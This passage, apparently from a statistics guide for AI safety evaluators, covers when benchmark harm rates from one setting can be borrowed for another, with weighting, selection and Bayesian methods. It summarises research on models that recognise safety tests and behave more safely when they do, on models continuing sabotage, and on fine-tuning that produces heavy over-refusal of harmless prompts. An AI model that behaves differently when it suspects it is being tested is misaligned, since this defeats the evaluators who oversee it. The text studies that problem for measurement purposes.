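The 4.8-point difference on BBQ is a sevenfold drop in the share of unsafe answers, from 5.7% to 0.8%. Some of that gap may come from the scoring rather than the format, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge scored the open-ended ones.

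No fixed correction could convert scores from one question format to the other, because the difference between formats varies by model. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher with open-ended questions and GPT-5.2 only 2.9 points higher, which reversed their ranking. An external evaluation that used the wrong format therefore has to be rerun or left out.

Averages over models were just as misleading for comparing scaffolds. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. An evaluator who applied the effect measured on Llama 4 to Opus 4.6 would have been wrong by 35.6 points.

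An average over benchmarks can hide large changes on individual ones. In Gringras's tests, the multi-agent scaffold lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points, within the ±2 points that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible. But it lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1.

Some of these effects arose because map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. When Gringras put them back, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the safety they had lost, but the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none. The instructions inside a scaffold also mattered. A chain of four calls that told models to review their answers aggressively for bias lowered BBQ accuracy by 2 to 22 points compared with direct answers. A chain of four calls with minimal instructions changed it by less than 4 points for every model.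 Two laboratories that both report "a multi-agent scaffold" may therefore have tested quite different things, so the evaluator should ask for the code.

The study used only simple scaffolds and tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, not dangerous behaviour. Opus 4.6 also helped build the software that tested it, although the main map-reduce result held without Opus.

### What a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 means

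Gringras also asked whether a model's average safety score would survive a change of benchmarks and scaffolds. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, answers this with a coefficient between 0 and 1:

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{model}}{\sigma^2_{model}+\sigma^2_{error}}.$$

Here σ²_model is the variance between models' true average scores across all the benchmarks and scaffolds a tester might have used. σ²_error is the variance that comes from using only some of them, since models differ in how they react to each one. G ranges from 0, where the differences between models' average scores reflect only the choice of tests, to 1, where that choice doesn't affect how models compare.

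Gringras estimated G at 0.251, so about a quarter of the variation in average scores reflects lasting differences between models. His figures imply that the models' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the choice of tests adds an error of about 4.5 points. Tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the scaffolds to eight would raise G to only 0.51.

With only five models, the 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the data can't show whether the average score is useless or very good. (The earlier forum post gave G as 0.000, from data that still included some faulty records.) This evidence is too weak to justify borrowing an overall safety score. The largest source of random variation was how particular models responded to particular benchmarks, so a rate difference between two benchmarks measured on one model may not hold for another.

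### New versions of a model

Version changes are easy to detect if the laboratory recorded the exact version, but their effect is hard to predict. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether Anthropic's models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, Opus 4.7 never did, and Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. Borrowing the Opus 4.6 rate would have overstated the rate for Opus 4.7 and understated it by more than half for Mythos Preview.

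A new version may also improve more on some prompts than on others. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared o3 with a GPT-5 reasoning model on prompts from ChatGPT users. Safety rose by 10 points on malicious prompts, by 9 on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, and by less on harmless ones. Subtracting the overall improvement from the old rates would therefore be wrong for any set with a different mix of prompts. Results from an old version are usable only alongside new runs that measure the change.

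### Leaked prompts

Public prompts can end up in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes detecting this by showing a model several examples from a benchmark and letting it continue the text. In tests of four public base models on 20 benchmarks, some models wrote out full test examples, including questions and answers, that were not in their input.

That evidence is about benchmarks in general. In a safety benchmark, a leak would probably lower the measured harm rate, because a developer training a model to refuse harmful requests could be training it to refuse the test's own prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on adversarial prompts cut the success rate on a jailbreak benchmark from 11.5% to about 2–3% for a model with 8 billion parameters. But the model then refused 74–84% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks,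 up from 20–22%. It had apparently learned to refuse a style of prompt, so a harmful request in another style might still succeed.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes recalculating capability scores with every leaked example marked wrong. For a harm rate, evaluators can similarly count the response to every leaked prompt as harmful, which gives a worst case. If a model responded harmfully to 50 of 1,000 external prompts, and 100 of the prompts it answered safely had leaked, the worst case would be 15%. Dropping the leaked prompts gives 50 in 900, or 5.6%, which is a more sensible estimate if the leaked prompts were otherwise like the rest. Evaluators can also write new prompts to the benchmark's specification and see whether the rate rises.

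### Tests that a model recognises

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it has never seen the prompts. How often this happens varies greatly between models. In 2026, Neo Research tested models with fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%.

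Small changes in training can matter too. Two versions of the open model OLMo 3 differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, but the newer one mentioned being tested roughly twice as often, according to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*.

Several experiments suggest that measured harm falls when models recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that voicing the suspicion of a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues, who found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. *When Do Language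 Models Cross the Line?* found that telling models about an evaluation moved all three measured behaviours in the apparently safer direction.

The evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and notes that earlier work used only English. Recognising a test can also increase harmful behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* explains that a model may comply more readily if it concludes that a request has no real consequences. The effect seems to depend heavily on the kind of test the model suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability rather than a test of safety.

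On the balance of evidence, public safety benchmarks probably give rates that are too low, because their prompts tend to look like safety tests and developers could easily have trained on them. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 3% of prompts when it recognises a test and 8% when it doesn't. If it recognises 60% of the external prompts as tests and 10% of the internal ones, its rates of harmful responses are 5% and 7.5%. This 2.5-point difference exceeds the 2.3 points at which pooling stops helping, and borrowing the external results would make the model look safer than it is.

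If the internal evaluation's prompts look as artificial as the external ones, both rates will be too low by a similar amount, so δ will be near zero and comparing the two sets will not reveal the problem. Drawing internal prompts from real use helps.

Evaluators can search a model's reasoning for remarks about tests. Researchers did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) and found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 seldom expressed a firm belief that it was in a safety evaluation. But a lack of such remarks is weak evidence that a model is unaware of a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Mythos behaved as if it knew about a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the effects of changing a model's test awareness vary in both size and direction, so evaluators shouldn't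 apply a correction measured on one model to another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, raises the possibility that apparent recognition is sometimes only a response to a prompt's format.

The most direct check is to rewrite some external prompts to resemble ordinary use and run both versions. If the realistic version produces harmful behaviour more often, the evaluator has good reason to distrust the public rate, whatever the cause.

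### A bridging sample

A bridging sample measures the combined effect of differences in test conditions and model version. The evaluator picks external prompts at random, runs them on the target model under the internal test conditions, and compares each new verdict with the stored external verdict. The prompts and the judge are the same, so any systematic difference comes from the model or the test conditions.

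The evaluator has to randomly choose which prompts to rerun. If the evaluator reruns only attacks that succeeded before, the rate will fall even if nothing has changed, for the reason given above for red-team sets.

Let q be the share of prompts on which the two verdicts differ. When the two rates are close, the standard error of their difference is about √(q/n), so a 95% interval of ±2 points needs

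$$n\approx q\left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 9{,}604\,q.$$

If both rates are 5% and the verdicts are unrelated, q, the share of prompts whose verdict changes, is 9.5% and the evaluator needs about 910 prompts. If one prompt in ten elicits the behaviour half the time and the rest never do, q is 5% and about 480 prompts are enough. Even if no verdict changes, the evaluator needs 183 prompts to put an upper limit of 2% on q with an exact 95% interval. Verdicts changed more often in Gringras's paired comparisons, where 14.8% differed between direct answers and scaffolds, which would require about 1,400 prompts.

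| Bridged prompts | 95% interval, unrelated verdicts (points) | 95% interval, one prompt in ten works half the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.0 | ±4.4 |
| 200 | ±4.3 | ±3.1 |
| 500 | ±2.7 | ±2.0 |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±1.4 |

An interval of ±2 points shows that the difference is under 2 points only if the interval is centred on zero. An equivalence test with Gringras's ±2-point margin requires the whole 90% interval to lie inside that margin. Even if the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing the test needs about 1,070 prompts in the more favourable case and 2,030 in the other, but the external set has only 1,000.

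Each agent run costs $30 and takes twenty minutes to review, so 480 bridged prompts would cost $14,400 and take 160 hours to review. The same money and time would cover 480 new internal runs, which would cut the internal standard error from 2.18 points to 0.9 and leave little reason to borrow external results.

A hundred bridged runs are still useful, since they differ from the internal results only in their prompts, and reweighting may correct for that. Using these runs directly is better than subtracting their measured difference from the old external rate, because the subtraction would add a standard error of 2.2 to 3.1 points, at least as large as that of the internal estimate.

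### Why two sound inferences may not make a third

An evaluator who lacks the resources for a complete check may combine partial ones, but the resulting estimate can be wrong even when each finding is correct. Suppose all the external prompts are plain requests, while half of the internal ones use role-play. On the old model, both kinds of prompt have a harm rate of 5%, so the two sets match. A bridging sample then shows that plain requests still have a rate of 5% on the new model. If retraining raised the rate for role-play to 12%, the new model's internal harm rate is 8.5%, not the 5% the evaluator would infer from the two checks.

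Reynolds (2026) analyses this kind of mistake in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. He calls an extension from observed to unobserved cases "projectible" if the evidence justifies it, and argues that two justified extensions don't automatically form a justified chain. The end of the first has to match the start of the second in the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In the role-play example, the first finding ends with internal prompts and the second starts with external prompts, both on the old model. The populations differ, so the two findings don't form a justified chain.

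Inferences can also fit together and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Reynolds imagines lawyers who catch 90% of the defects in drafts by several AI systems. The defects in drafts by the systems with the best benchmark scores are mostly subtle omissions of a relevant case, which the lawyers tend to miss. The 90% is correct as an average across the systems, but it overstates the share of defects the lawyers catch in drafts by the top-scoring ones.

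Averaging a change between model versions across prompt categories causes the same problem. Suppose a new version raises the rate of harmful behaviour on cybercrime prompts by 10 percentage points and leaves the rate on fraud prompts unchanged. A bridging sample from the external set, which is 40% cybercrime, will show a rise of 4 points. In the target distribution, which is 70% cybercrime, the rise is 7 points.

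It is safer to change the model and conditions first and the prompt mix second. The evaluator runs external prompts under internal conditions, calculates a rate for each category, and then reweights those rates to the target distribution. The evaluator must still assume that prompts within a category are alike. The result will also be imprecise, because 100 of these runs would include only about 40 on cybercrime.

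Reynolds also points out that direct evidence from the target setting can replace a chain of inferences, and that this is often better than completing the chain. For an evaluator, that usually means running new internal prompts instead of a bridging sample.

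## Selecting comparable results one by one

An external set that passes screening may still include results that aren't comparable to the internal ones. For example, its fraud prompts may resemble the internal ones while its cybercrime prompts are too easy. Simple pooling uses all the results, and test-then-pool accepts or rejects them together. Selective borrowing is meant to keep only the comparable ones.

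Selection deals with outcome drift, so the evaluator first needs an estimate that corrects for differences in recorded features.

### Matching many features at once

Reweighting by category becomes impractical when there are many features, because few prompts share the same combination. Calibration weighting, which Gao and colleagues use for patients, only has to match averages. The evaluator lists the features to match, g(X), and gives each external result j a weight q_j so that the weighted external totals equal the internal ones:

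$$\sum_{j\in ext} q_j\,g(X_j)=\sum_{i\in int} g(X_i).$$

Many sets of weights satisfy this equation. The method picks the most even set by minimising Σ q_j log q_j, because very uneven weights make an estimate less precise.

Suppose 50% of the 1,000 external prompts are multi-turn, and 20% of both the multi-turn and single-turn prompts are non-English. Internally, 75% of prompts are multi-turn and 40% are non-English. The weights, scaled to average 1, are 3 for a non-English multi-turn prompt, 0.375 for an English single-turn prompt, and in between for the other two kinds. The weighted external shares match the internal ones, but the weighted set is only as precise as 640 equally weighted results.

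The method matches only the characteristics on the list. For example, 38% of the internal prompts might be both multi-turn and non-English, compared with only 30% of the weighted external set. If the harm rate is 20% for those prompts and 3% for all others, the weighted estimate is 8.1%, while the true rate is 9.5%. If someone thinks of this combination, adding it to the list fixes the problem.

### Two models, only one of which has to be right

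Gao's team combine the weights with an outcome model, which predicts the result from the recorded features. The combination is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the outcome model is correct.

The clinical version compares treated patients with controls, but an evaluator who wants one model's harm rate needs only the control half. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Estimation and Inference with Selective Borrowing in Hybrid Controlled Trials*, give a formula for that half. Every internal prompt goes to the same model, so the probability of treatment is zero, and the formula simplifies to

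$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\left[\sum_{i\in int}\hat\mu(X_i)+\sum_{i\in int\,\cup\,ext}\hat\pi(X_i)\{Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i)\}\right].$$

Here n is the number of internal prompts, μ̂(x) is the predicted probability of harm for a prompt with features x, and π̂(x) is the estimated probability that a result with those features is internal. The first sum predicts the harm rate, and the second corrects the prediction with the actual verdicts. (The simplification also assumes that verdicts are equally variable in both sources once the features are fixed. For yes-or-no verdicts, this follows from exchangeability.)

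The external set from the category example has 12 harmful responses to 600 fraud prompts and 38 to 400 cybercrime prompts. Suppose the internal evaluation found 1 harmful response to 30 fraud prompts and 4 to 70 cybercrime prompts.

| Predicted probability of harm | Estimated probability of being internal | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each category | Separate for each category | 6.9% |
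| 5% for every prompt | Separate for each category | 6.9% |
| Separate for each category | 1 in 11 for every prompt | 6.9% |
| 5% for every prompt | 1 in 11 for every prompt | 5.0% |

Ignoring the category in one of the models does no damage here. Ignoring it in both gives the simple pooled rate.

The formula also handles gaps in the data. If a kind of prompt is missing from the external set, π̂ is 1 and the estimate relies on the internal verdicts. If a kind never occurs in the target distribution, π̂ is 0 and the external results for it get no weight. However, double robustness does not protect against outcome drift.

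### Estimating a bias for each result

Gao and colleagues handle drift by giving every external patient a bias term. For an evaluator, the term for external result j is

$$b_j=\mu_{ext}(X_j)-\mu_{int}(X_j),$$

the difference between the external and internal harm rates for prompts with the features of result j. The evaluator fits an outcome model to each source and subtracts the predictions to get a first estimate, b̂_j. Because of random error, hardly any of these estimates will be exactly zero, even for comparable results. The adaptive lasso, a standard method for setting small estimates to zero, therefore replaces them with the values that minimise

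$$(\hat b-b)^{\top}\hat\Sigma_b^{-1}(\hat b-b)+\lambda\sum_{j\in ext}\frac{|b_j|}{|\hat b_j|^{\nu}}.$$

The first part keeps the new values near the first estimates, but lets them move further where those estimates are imprecise. The second part penalises values other than zero, most heavily where the first estimate was already small. Σ̂_b is the estimated covariance matrix of the first estimates, and cross-validation sets λ and ν. The evaluator keeps the external results whose bias term is estimated as exactly zero and uses them in the doubly robust formula.

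The method keeps or drops results for prompts with the same recorded features together, rather than individually, because a bias term depends only on those features. If the first estimates were independent and ν were 1, the method would keep a result whenever |b̂_j| was at most √(λ/2) standard errors. With λ = 8, the cutoff would be two standard errors, which amounts to running test-then-pool separately for each kind of prompt.

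Gao's team prove that the method keeps exactly the right patients with a probability that approaches 1 as the samples grow. One condition is that the smallest non-zero bias stays large compared with the error in the outcome models. A small evaluation is unlikely to meet this condition. With 25 internal and 250 external results in one harm domain, and a harm rate near 5%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the true difference is also 4.6 points, which is the break-even point for pooling, a cutoff of two standard errors keeps the domain's external results about 84% of the time.

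In simulations with 200 treated patients, 20 to 100 trial controls and 3,000 external controls, the method had a lower mean squared error than an analysis of the trial alone, even when an unrecorded factor made the external patients different. But when there were few trial controls and such a difference, it slightly too often found effects that didn't exist. Gao and colleagues attributed this to selection errors.

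The gain was small when the researchers applied the method to a real insulin trial with 153 control patients and 444 more available from another trial. The 95% interval for the effect on blood sugar was 0.28 units wide with the trial data alone. Adding the selected external patients made it 0.29 or 0.27 wide, depending on the outcome model, although the paper describes both intervals as narrower. The researchers then shrank the trial's control group at random. The trial alone needed more than 25 controls for an 80% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect, while 15 were enough with borrowing, so the 444 external patients replaced about ten trial controls.

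### Ranking results by their influence

Yang and colleagues object that the adaptive lasso uses only average differences. It can therefore keep patients with very erratic outcomes if their average is about right, and a few outliers can distort the outcome model it fits to the external data. They instead measure how much the trial's own outcome model would change if one external patient were added, and count the patient as comparable if the model barely changes.

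Refitting the model for every external result would be slow, so the method uses an approximation based on derivatives. Let L be the squared prediction error for one result, ∇L its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H the average matrix of second derivatives over the internal results. The influence score of external result z is

$$IF(z)=\sum_{i\in int}\left|\nabla L(Z_i)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)\right|.$$

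Adding z changes the parameters in proportion to H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying by ∇L(Z_i) gives the change in the prediction error for internal result i, and the sum adds up the sizes of these changes.

If the model predicts the same value for everyone, the score is proportional to the distance between the external outcome and the internal average. That makes sense for a continuous outcome such as earnings. But with yes-or-no verdicts and a 5% harm rate, a harmful result scores 19 times as high as a safe one, so the method would borrow the safe results first.

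The evaluator sorts the external results by score and forms nested sets, such as the 10 results with the lowest scores and then the 50 lowest. The doubly robust formula gives an estimate for each set of K results. A larger K reduces the variance but includes less comparable results.

Yang's team derive the bias of the estimate when exchangeability fails. For a single harm rate, their formula becomes

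$$\text{bias}=E\bigl[\{1-\pi(X)\}\,b(X)\mid \text{internal}\bigr],$$

where b(X) is the external rate minus the internal rate for prompts with features X. Without covariates, this is the wδ of simple pooling.

Suppose the fraud rates match, but the external cybercrime rate is 9.5% and the internal one is 14%. Cybercrime makes up 70% of the internal prompts, and 400 of the 470 cybercrime results are external, so the bias is 0.7 × 0.85 × (−4.5) = −2.7 points. A perfect selection method would remove the bias by dropping all the external cybercrime results, but it would also remove nearly all the benefit of borrowing. With 100 internal prompts, the standard error would fall only from 3.0 to 2.9 points, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the cybercrime rate.

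### The influence method in experiments

The first simulation in the 2025 paper had 300 treated patients, 100 trial controls and 800 external controls. It used eight covariates, which were linearly related to the outcome. The external outcomes were noisier and followed a slightly different rule.

| Data used | Estimated standard deviation | Difference from the trial-only estimate | Implied mean squared error, compared with trial only |
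|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0.1075 | – | – |
| Trial and all 800 external | 0.0912 | 0.0951 | +50% |
| Trial and 50 chosen by adaptive lasso | 0.1032 | 0.0964 | +73% |
| Trial and 10 chosen by influence | 0.0963 | 0.0005 | −20% |
| Trial and 50 chosen by influence | 0.0902 | 0.0075 | −29% |
| Trial and 250 chosen by influence | 0.0807 | 0.0252 | −38% |

The paper's measure of bias is the difference from the trial-only estimate, which itself has a standard deviation of 0.1075. A method that ignored the external data would have a difference of zero. A difference of 0.0075 therefore shows that the method agreed closely with the trial, not that its estimate was within 0.0075 of the true effect.

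The standard deviations are probably too small as well. Adding ten controls of equal quality to 100 could lower the standard deviation by at most 5%, to 0.1025, but the table gives 0.0963. This is probably because the method picks patients whose outcomes are close to the model's predictions, which makes outcomes in general look less variable than they are.

The benefit was smaller in a simulation with a nonlinear relationship. Borrowing the 50 patients chosen by influence lowered the mean squared error by 8%, while borrowing everyone made the error almost five times as large. In the job-training data, Yang and colleagues combined 185 trainees and 80 controls from a randomised programme with 123 people from an income survey. Borrowing 35 of the survey group changed the estimate very little and reduced its standard deviation by 3%.

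Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimation in Trials through Adaptive Borrowing of External Controls*, because they measure the bias in their simulations against the true effect. The simulations had 200 treated patients, 100 trial controls and 1,000 external controls. The true effect was 0.246 in the linear case.

| Data used | Estimate | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | External controls used |
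|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0.254 | 0.120 | 0.015 | 0 |
| All external controls | 0.147 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 1,000 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.219 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 209 |
| Influence | 0.247 | 0.080 | 0.006 | 400 |
| Influence, after correcting outcomes | 0.251 | 0.078 | 0.006 | 650 |

A 60% fall in mean squared error is large, but the paper reports it for the K with the lowest error, and someone who had to estimate that error without knowing the true effect would probably do somewhat worse. In the job-training data, the improvement was again smaller. The estimated gain in yearly earnings was $2,264 from the trial alone, with a standard deviation of $665, and $2,283 after borrowing 25 people selected by influence, with a standard deviation of $641.

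The method in the last row of the table has an extra step for external sets with few comparable results. The researchers estimate how the bias depends on the covariates, subtract the estimated bias from each external outcome, and then select from the corrected results. In the nonlinear simulation, where the true effect was 0.127, this correction alone moved the full-borrowing estimate from −0.095 to 0.091.

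The correction is much less useful if the bias is the same for every prompt. Suppose 5 of 100 internal results and 80 of 1,000 external ones are harmful. The estimated bias is 3 points, and subtracting it gives a corrected external rate of 5%. The combined estimate is still 5%, so the external data add no information. But a standard error that treats the corrected results as ordinary data will shrink as if there were 1,100 internal results. The paper calculates its standard deviations this way, with no term for the error in the correction. External results can help only if the evaluator knows something about the bias in advance, for example that it varies smoothly with prompt length.

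### Choosing how many to keep

To choose K without knowing the true bias, Yang's team use the difference between the borrowed estimate and the trial-only one. The estimated mean squared error of the harm rate from a set S is then

$$\widehat{MSE}(S)=(\hat\theta_S-\hat\theta_{int})^2+\widehat{Var}(\hat\theta_S),$$

and the chosen K is the one that makes it smallest. This is reasonable in a large trial. With 100 internal prompts, the first term is mostly noise.

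The problem is easiest to see when the only options are to borrow all 1,000 external results or none. The estimated error is lower with borrowing whenever the observed difference between the two rates is less than one standard error, or 2.3 points. Choosing the option with the lower estimated error is therefore test-then-pool with a stricter test. When the true rates match, this rule pools 68% of the time, and the typical error is 1.97 points, compared with 2.18 for the internal estimate. When the true rates differ by about 4 points, the typical error rises to 2.4. The rule can reduce the error by about 10% or increase it by about 11%, so it is hardly worth using.

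The more freely a method can choose among external results, the more random error can influence its choice. Suppose the internal and external rates are both 5%, but the internal evaluation finds only two harmful responses in 100. It would find two or fewer about one time in eight. A method free to drop any external result could discard 31 of the 50 harmful responses among the 1,000 external results. The remaining external rate would be 2%, the estimated bias would be almost zero, and the combined data would have 21 harmful responses in 1,069. The resulting interval, from 1.2% to 3.0%, excludes the true rate, whereas the internal interval of 0.2% to 7.0% contains it. No published method is this unrestrained, but all of them judge external results by their agreement with the internal sample, some of which is due to chance.

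The 2026 paper proves that the procedure finds the best K as the trial grows, if the best set's mean squared error is lower than every other set's by a fixed margin. That condition is demanding because, in large samples, every unbiased set has an error close to zero, so the margins between them disappear. The theorem also assumes the ranking is already fixed, and a bad ranking may not contain a good set at any K.

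### Testing each result against the internal sample

Zhu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Statistical Validity and Power in Hybrid Controlled Trials*, use a different test of comparability, based on conformal inference. This is a family of methods that judge how unusual a new observation is by ranking it among earlier ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Estimation and Inference in Hybrid Controlled Trials for Binary Outcomes*, adapt it to yes-or-no outcomes. An evaluator would proceed as follows:

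1. Split the internal results at random into a training half and a calibration half.
2. For each external result, find the most similar training prompt with the same verdict. The distance between their features is the score.
3. Calculate a score for each calibration result in the same way.
4. Count the calibration results that score at least as high as the external one, add 1, and divide by the number of calibration results plus 1.

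An external result's p-value is the share of results that score at least as high as it does, counting the result itself. If five of 50 calibration results score as high, the p-value is 6/51, or 0.12. Liu and colleagues get better selections when they compare a result only with calibration results that have the same verdict. The evaluator keeps every external result whose p-value is above a threshold γ, so a threshold of 0 keeps them all and a threshold of 1 keeps none. The researchers choose a value in between by estimated mean squared error, which has the drawbacks described above.

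If an external result is exchangeable with the internal ones, its p-value is at or below γ with a probability of at most γ. This holds for samples of any size and doesn't require a correct outcome model, which is an advantage over the adaptive lasso. But the guarantee only limits how many exchangeable results the method drops, not how many non-exchangeable ones it keeps.

Liu's team point out that hidden bias is harder to detect with yes-or-no outcomes, because each outcome carries little information. A safe verdict is nearly as likely on a prompt with a 10% chance of harm as on one with a 2% chance. Since most internal results are safe, the score of a safe external result is close to its distance from the nearest internal prompt, whether that prompt's result was safe or harmful. At low harm rates, the method will therefore mainly drop prompts with unusual features rather than prompts with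 a different harm rate.

The 2026 tutorial by Zhu and colleagues shows how differently conformal selection and the adaptive lasso can treat the same data. It uses artificial records modelled on a lung cancer trial, with 167 treated patients, 168 controls and 335 matched external controls. The estimated gain in three-year survival from chemotherapy was 5.7 percentage points (standard error 4.7) using the trial alone, and 9.8 points (standard error 3.8) after borrowing all the external controls. Conformal selection kept 153 of the external controls and gave an estimate of 5.8 points (standard error 4.0), while the adaptive lasso kept only one.

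Neither selection shows clearly which patients were comparable. The conformal method dropped 54% of the external patients, but its threshold of 0.6 would drop up to 60% even if all of them were comparable. With the adaptive lasso, adding a single patient lowered the reported standard error by about 7%. One patient can't have supplied that much information, so the fall must come from how the software calculates the error.

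### A safeguard that needs randomisation

Zhu, Yang and Wang pair their selection method with a Fisher randomisation test, which controls the type I error rate however bad the external data are. The null hypothesis is that the treatment changed nobody's outcome. If so, each patient would have had the same outcome in the other arm, so the statistician can shuffle the treatment labels within the trial and know what the data would have looked like. External patients keep their control label. After each shuffle, the statistician repeats the entire analysis, including the selection. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an estimated effect at least as large as the original estimate.

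In the tutorial's data, using all 335 external patients gave an ordinary p-value of 0.009, which looks like strong evidence for chemotherapy, but the randomisation test gave 0.12. With conformal selection, the two p-values were 0.15 and 0.19, and for the trial alone both were about 0.23.

An evaluator who measures one model's harm rate can't use this test, because there are no treatment labels to shuffle. Shuffling the labels "internal" and "external" wouldn't work either, because nobody assigned prompts to those sources at random, and it would test the hypothesis that the sources match, not that the harm rate is 8% or more. The proof by Kopp-Schneider and colleagues still applies to a single rate with a one-sided limit, so selecting external results can't increase power without also increasing type I error.

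An evaluator can use the test when comparing two models, by assigning each internal prompt to the old or the new model at random and borrowing external results for the old one. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of analysis can gain power while strictly controlling error when some external results are unbiased and the others are biased enough for the bias to be detected. The test then shows whether the two models respond differently, which may be useful but doesn't establish that either model meets a limit.

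### What to record for each prompt

All of these methods depend on the recorded features. The real lung cancer trial had recorded how well patients could manage daily life, but the national database that supplied the external patients had not. No weighting method could adjust for a difference in this ability, and selection could help only as far as the difference affected survival. Benchmarks often lack equally important information. To select results one by one, an evaluator would need at least the following for every prompt, recorded in the same way in both sources.

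| Feature | What to record |
|---|---|
| Harm | Category, and the specific thing that the prompt asks for |
| Form | Language, length, number of turns |
| Attack | Type of attack, and any framing such as role-play or security research |
| Origin | Template or parent prompt, author or generator, and whether anyone selected it for its success |
| Difficulty | Harm rate on one or more reference models |
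| Exposure | Date of publication, signs of leakage, and how much it looks like a test |
| Conditions, if they vary within a set | Model version, system prompt, safeguards, tools, scaffold and randomness settings |

In their review of externally controlled trials, Zhu and colleagues advise leaving out two kinds of variable. The first is anything that happens after treatment begins, because it may be a result of the treatment. In an evaluation, this includes the length of the response, refusal phrases and remarks about being tested. The second is any variable that is linked to the treatment but doesn't affect the outcome. In an evaluation, the benchmark's name or file format is such a variable. It separates the two sources perfectly, so π would be 1 for every internal result and 0 for every external one, and nothing could be borrowed.

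Five harmful internal responses are far too few to fit an outcome model with this many features. The evaluator can instead train the outcome model on the external results and use its prediction as a single feature, which statisticians call a prognostic score. This also allows a safer kind of borrowing, because the external verdicts never enter the average and the evaluator doesn't have to assume exchangeability.

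For a single harm rate, this method works only if the evaluator also has many unscored prompts from the target distribution, such as logs of user requests. The evaluator averages the predictions over all of those prompts, then adds the average of verdict minus prediction across the 100 internal results. If the predictions are poor, the estimate stays unbiased but gains little precision, or even loses some. In the example above, predictions that distinguished only fraud from cybercrime would reduce the variance by less than 2%. But if one prompt in ten elicits harmful behaviour half the time and the rest never do, predictions that identified those prompts would reduce the variance by 47%, as much as adding 90 internal prompts would.

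## Down-weighting external results with a statistical model

Selective borrowing drops the external results that look different from the internal ones. Other methods keep all the external results but give each one less weight than an internal result. Most of these methods are Bayesian. The evaluator turns the external results into a prior for the internal harm rate, then updates that prior with the internal results to get a posterior, the distribution of beliefs about the rate after seeing the data.

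### The power prior

The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, is the simplest of these methods. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, a tutorial on Bayesian borrowing, write it as

$$\pi(\theta)\propto L_{ext}(\theta)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta).$$

Here L_ext(θ) is the probability of the external results if the harm rate is θ, π₀ is the prior before any data, and the power a₀ is a number between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no verdicts, this amounts to multiplying the external counts by a₀. If π₀ is flat, so that all rates are equally likely at the start, the posterior mean is

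$$\frac{1+y_{int}+a_0\,y_{ext}}{2+n_{int}+a_0\,n_{ext}},$$

where y is the number of harmful responses and n the number of results.

Suppose an external set has passed screening with 80 harmful responses in 1,000, and the internal evaluation again found 5 in 100.

| Power a₀ | External results count as | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 prompts | 5.9% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 0.1 | 100 prompts | 6.9% | 3.9% to 10.8% |
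| 1 | 1,000 prompts | 7.8% | 6.3% to 9.5% |

Without borrowing, the mean is 5.9% rather than 5% because a flat prior is equivalent to adding one harmful result and one safe one. If the true internal rate is 5%, the interval at a power of 0.1 contains it but the interval at full weight does not.

A difference between the internal and external rates limits how much the external data can be worth, but a fixed power does not account for this limit. At a power of 0.1, 100,000 external results would count as 10,000 internal prompts, however much the two rates differed. An evaluator who uses this prior should therefore choose how many internal prompts the external set may count for, and calculate the power from that number.

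Estimating the power a₀ from the data would be convenient. The normalised power prior is designed to do this by giving a₀ its own prior and estimating it together with the harm rate. It also divides the external likelihood by a constant that depends on a₀, because otherwise the external data would alter the prior on a₀.

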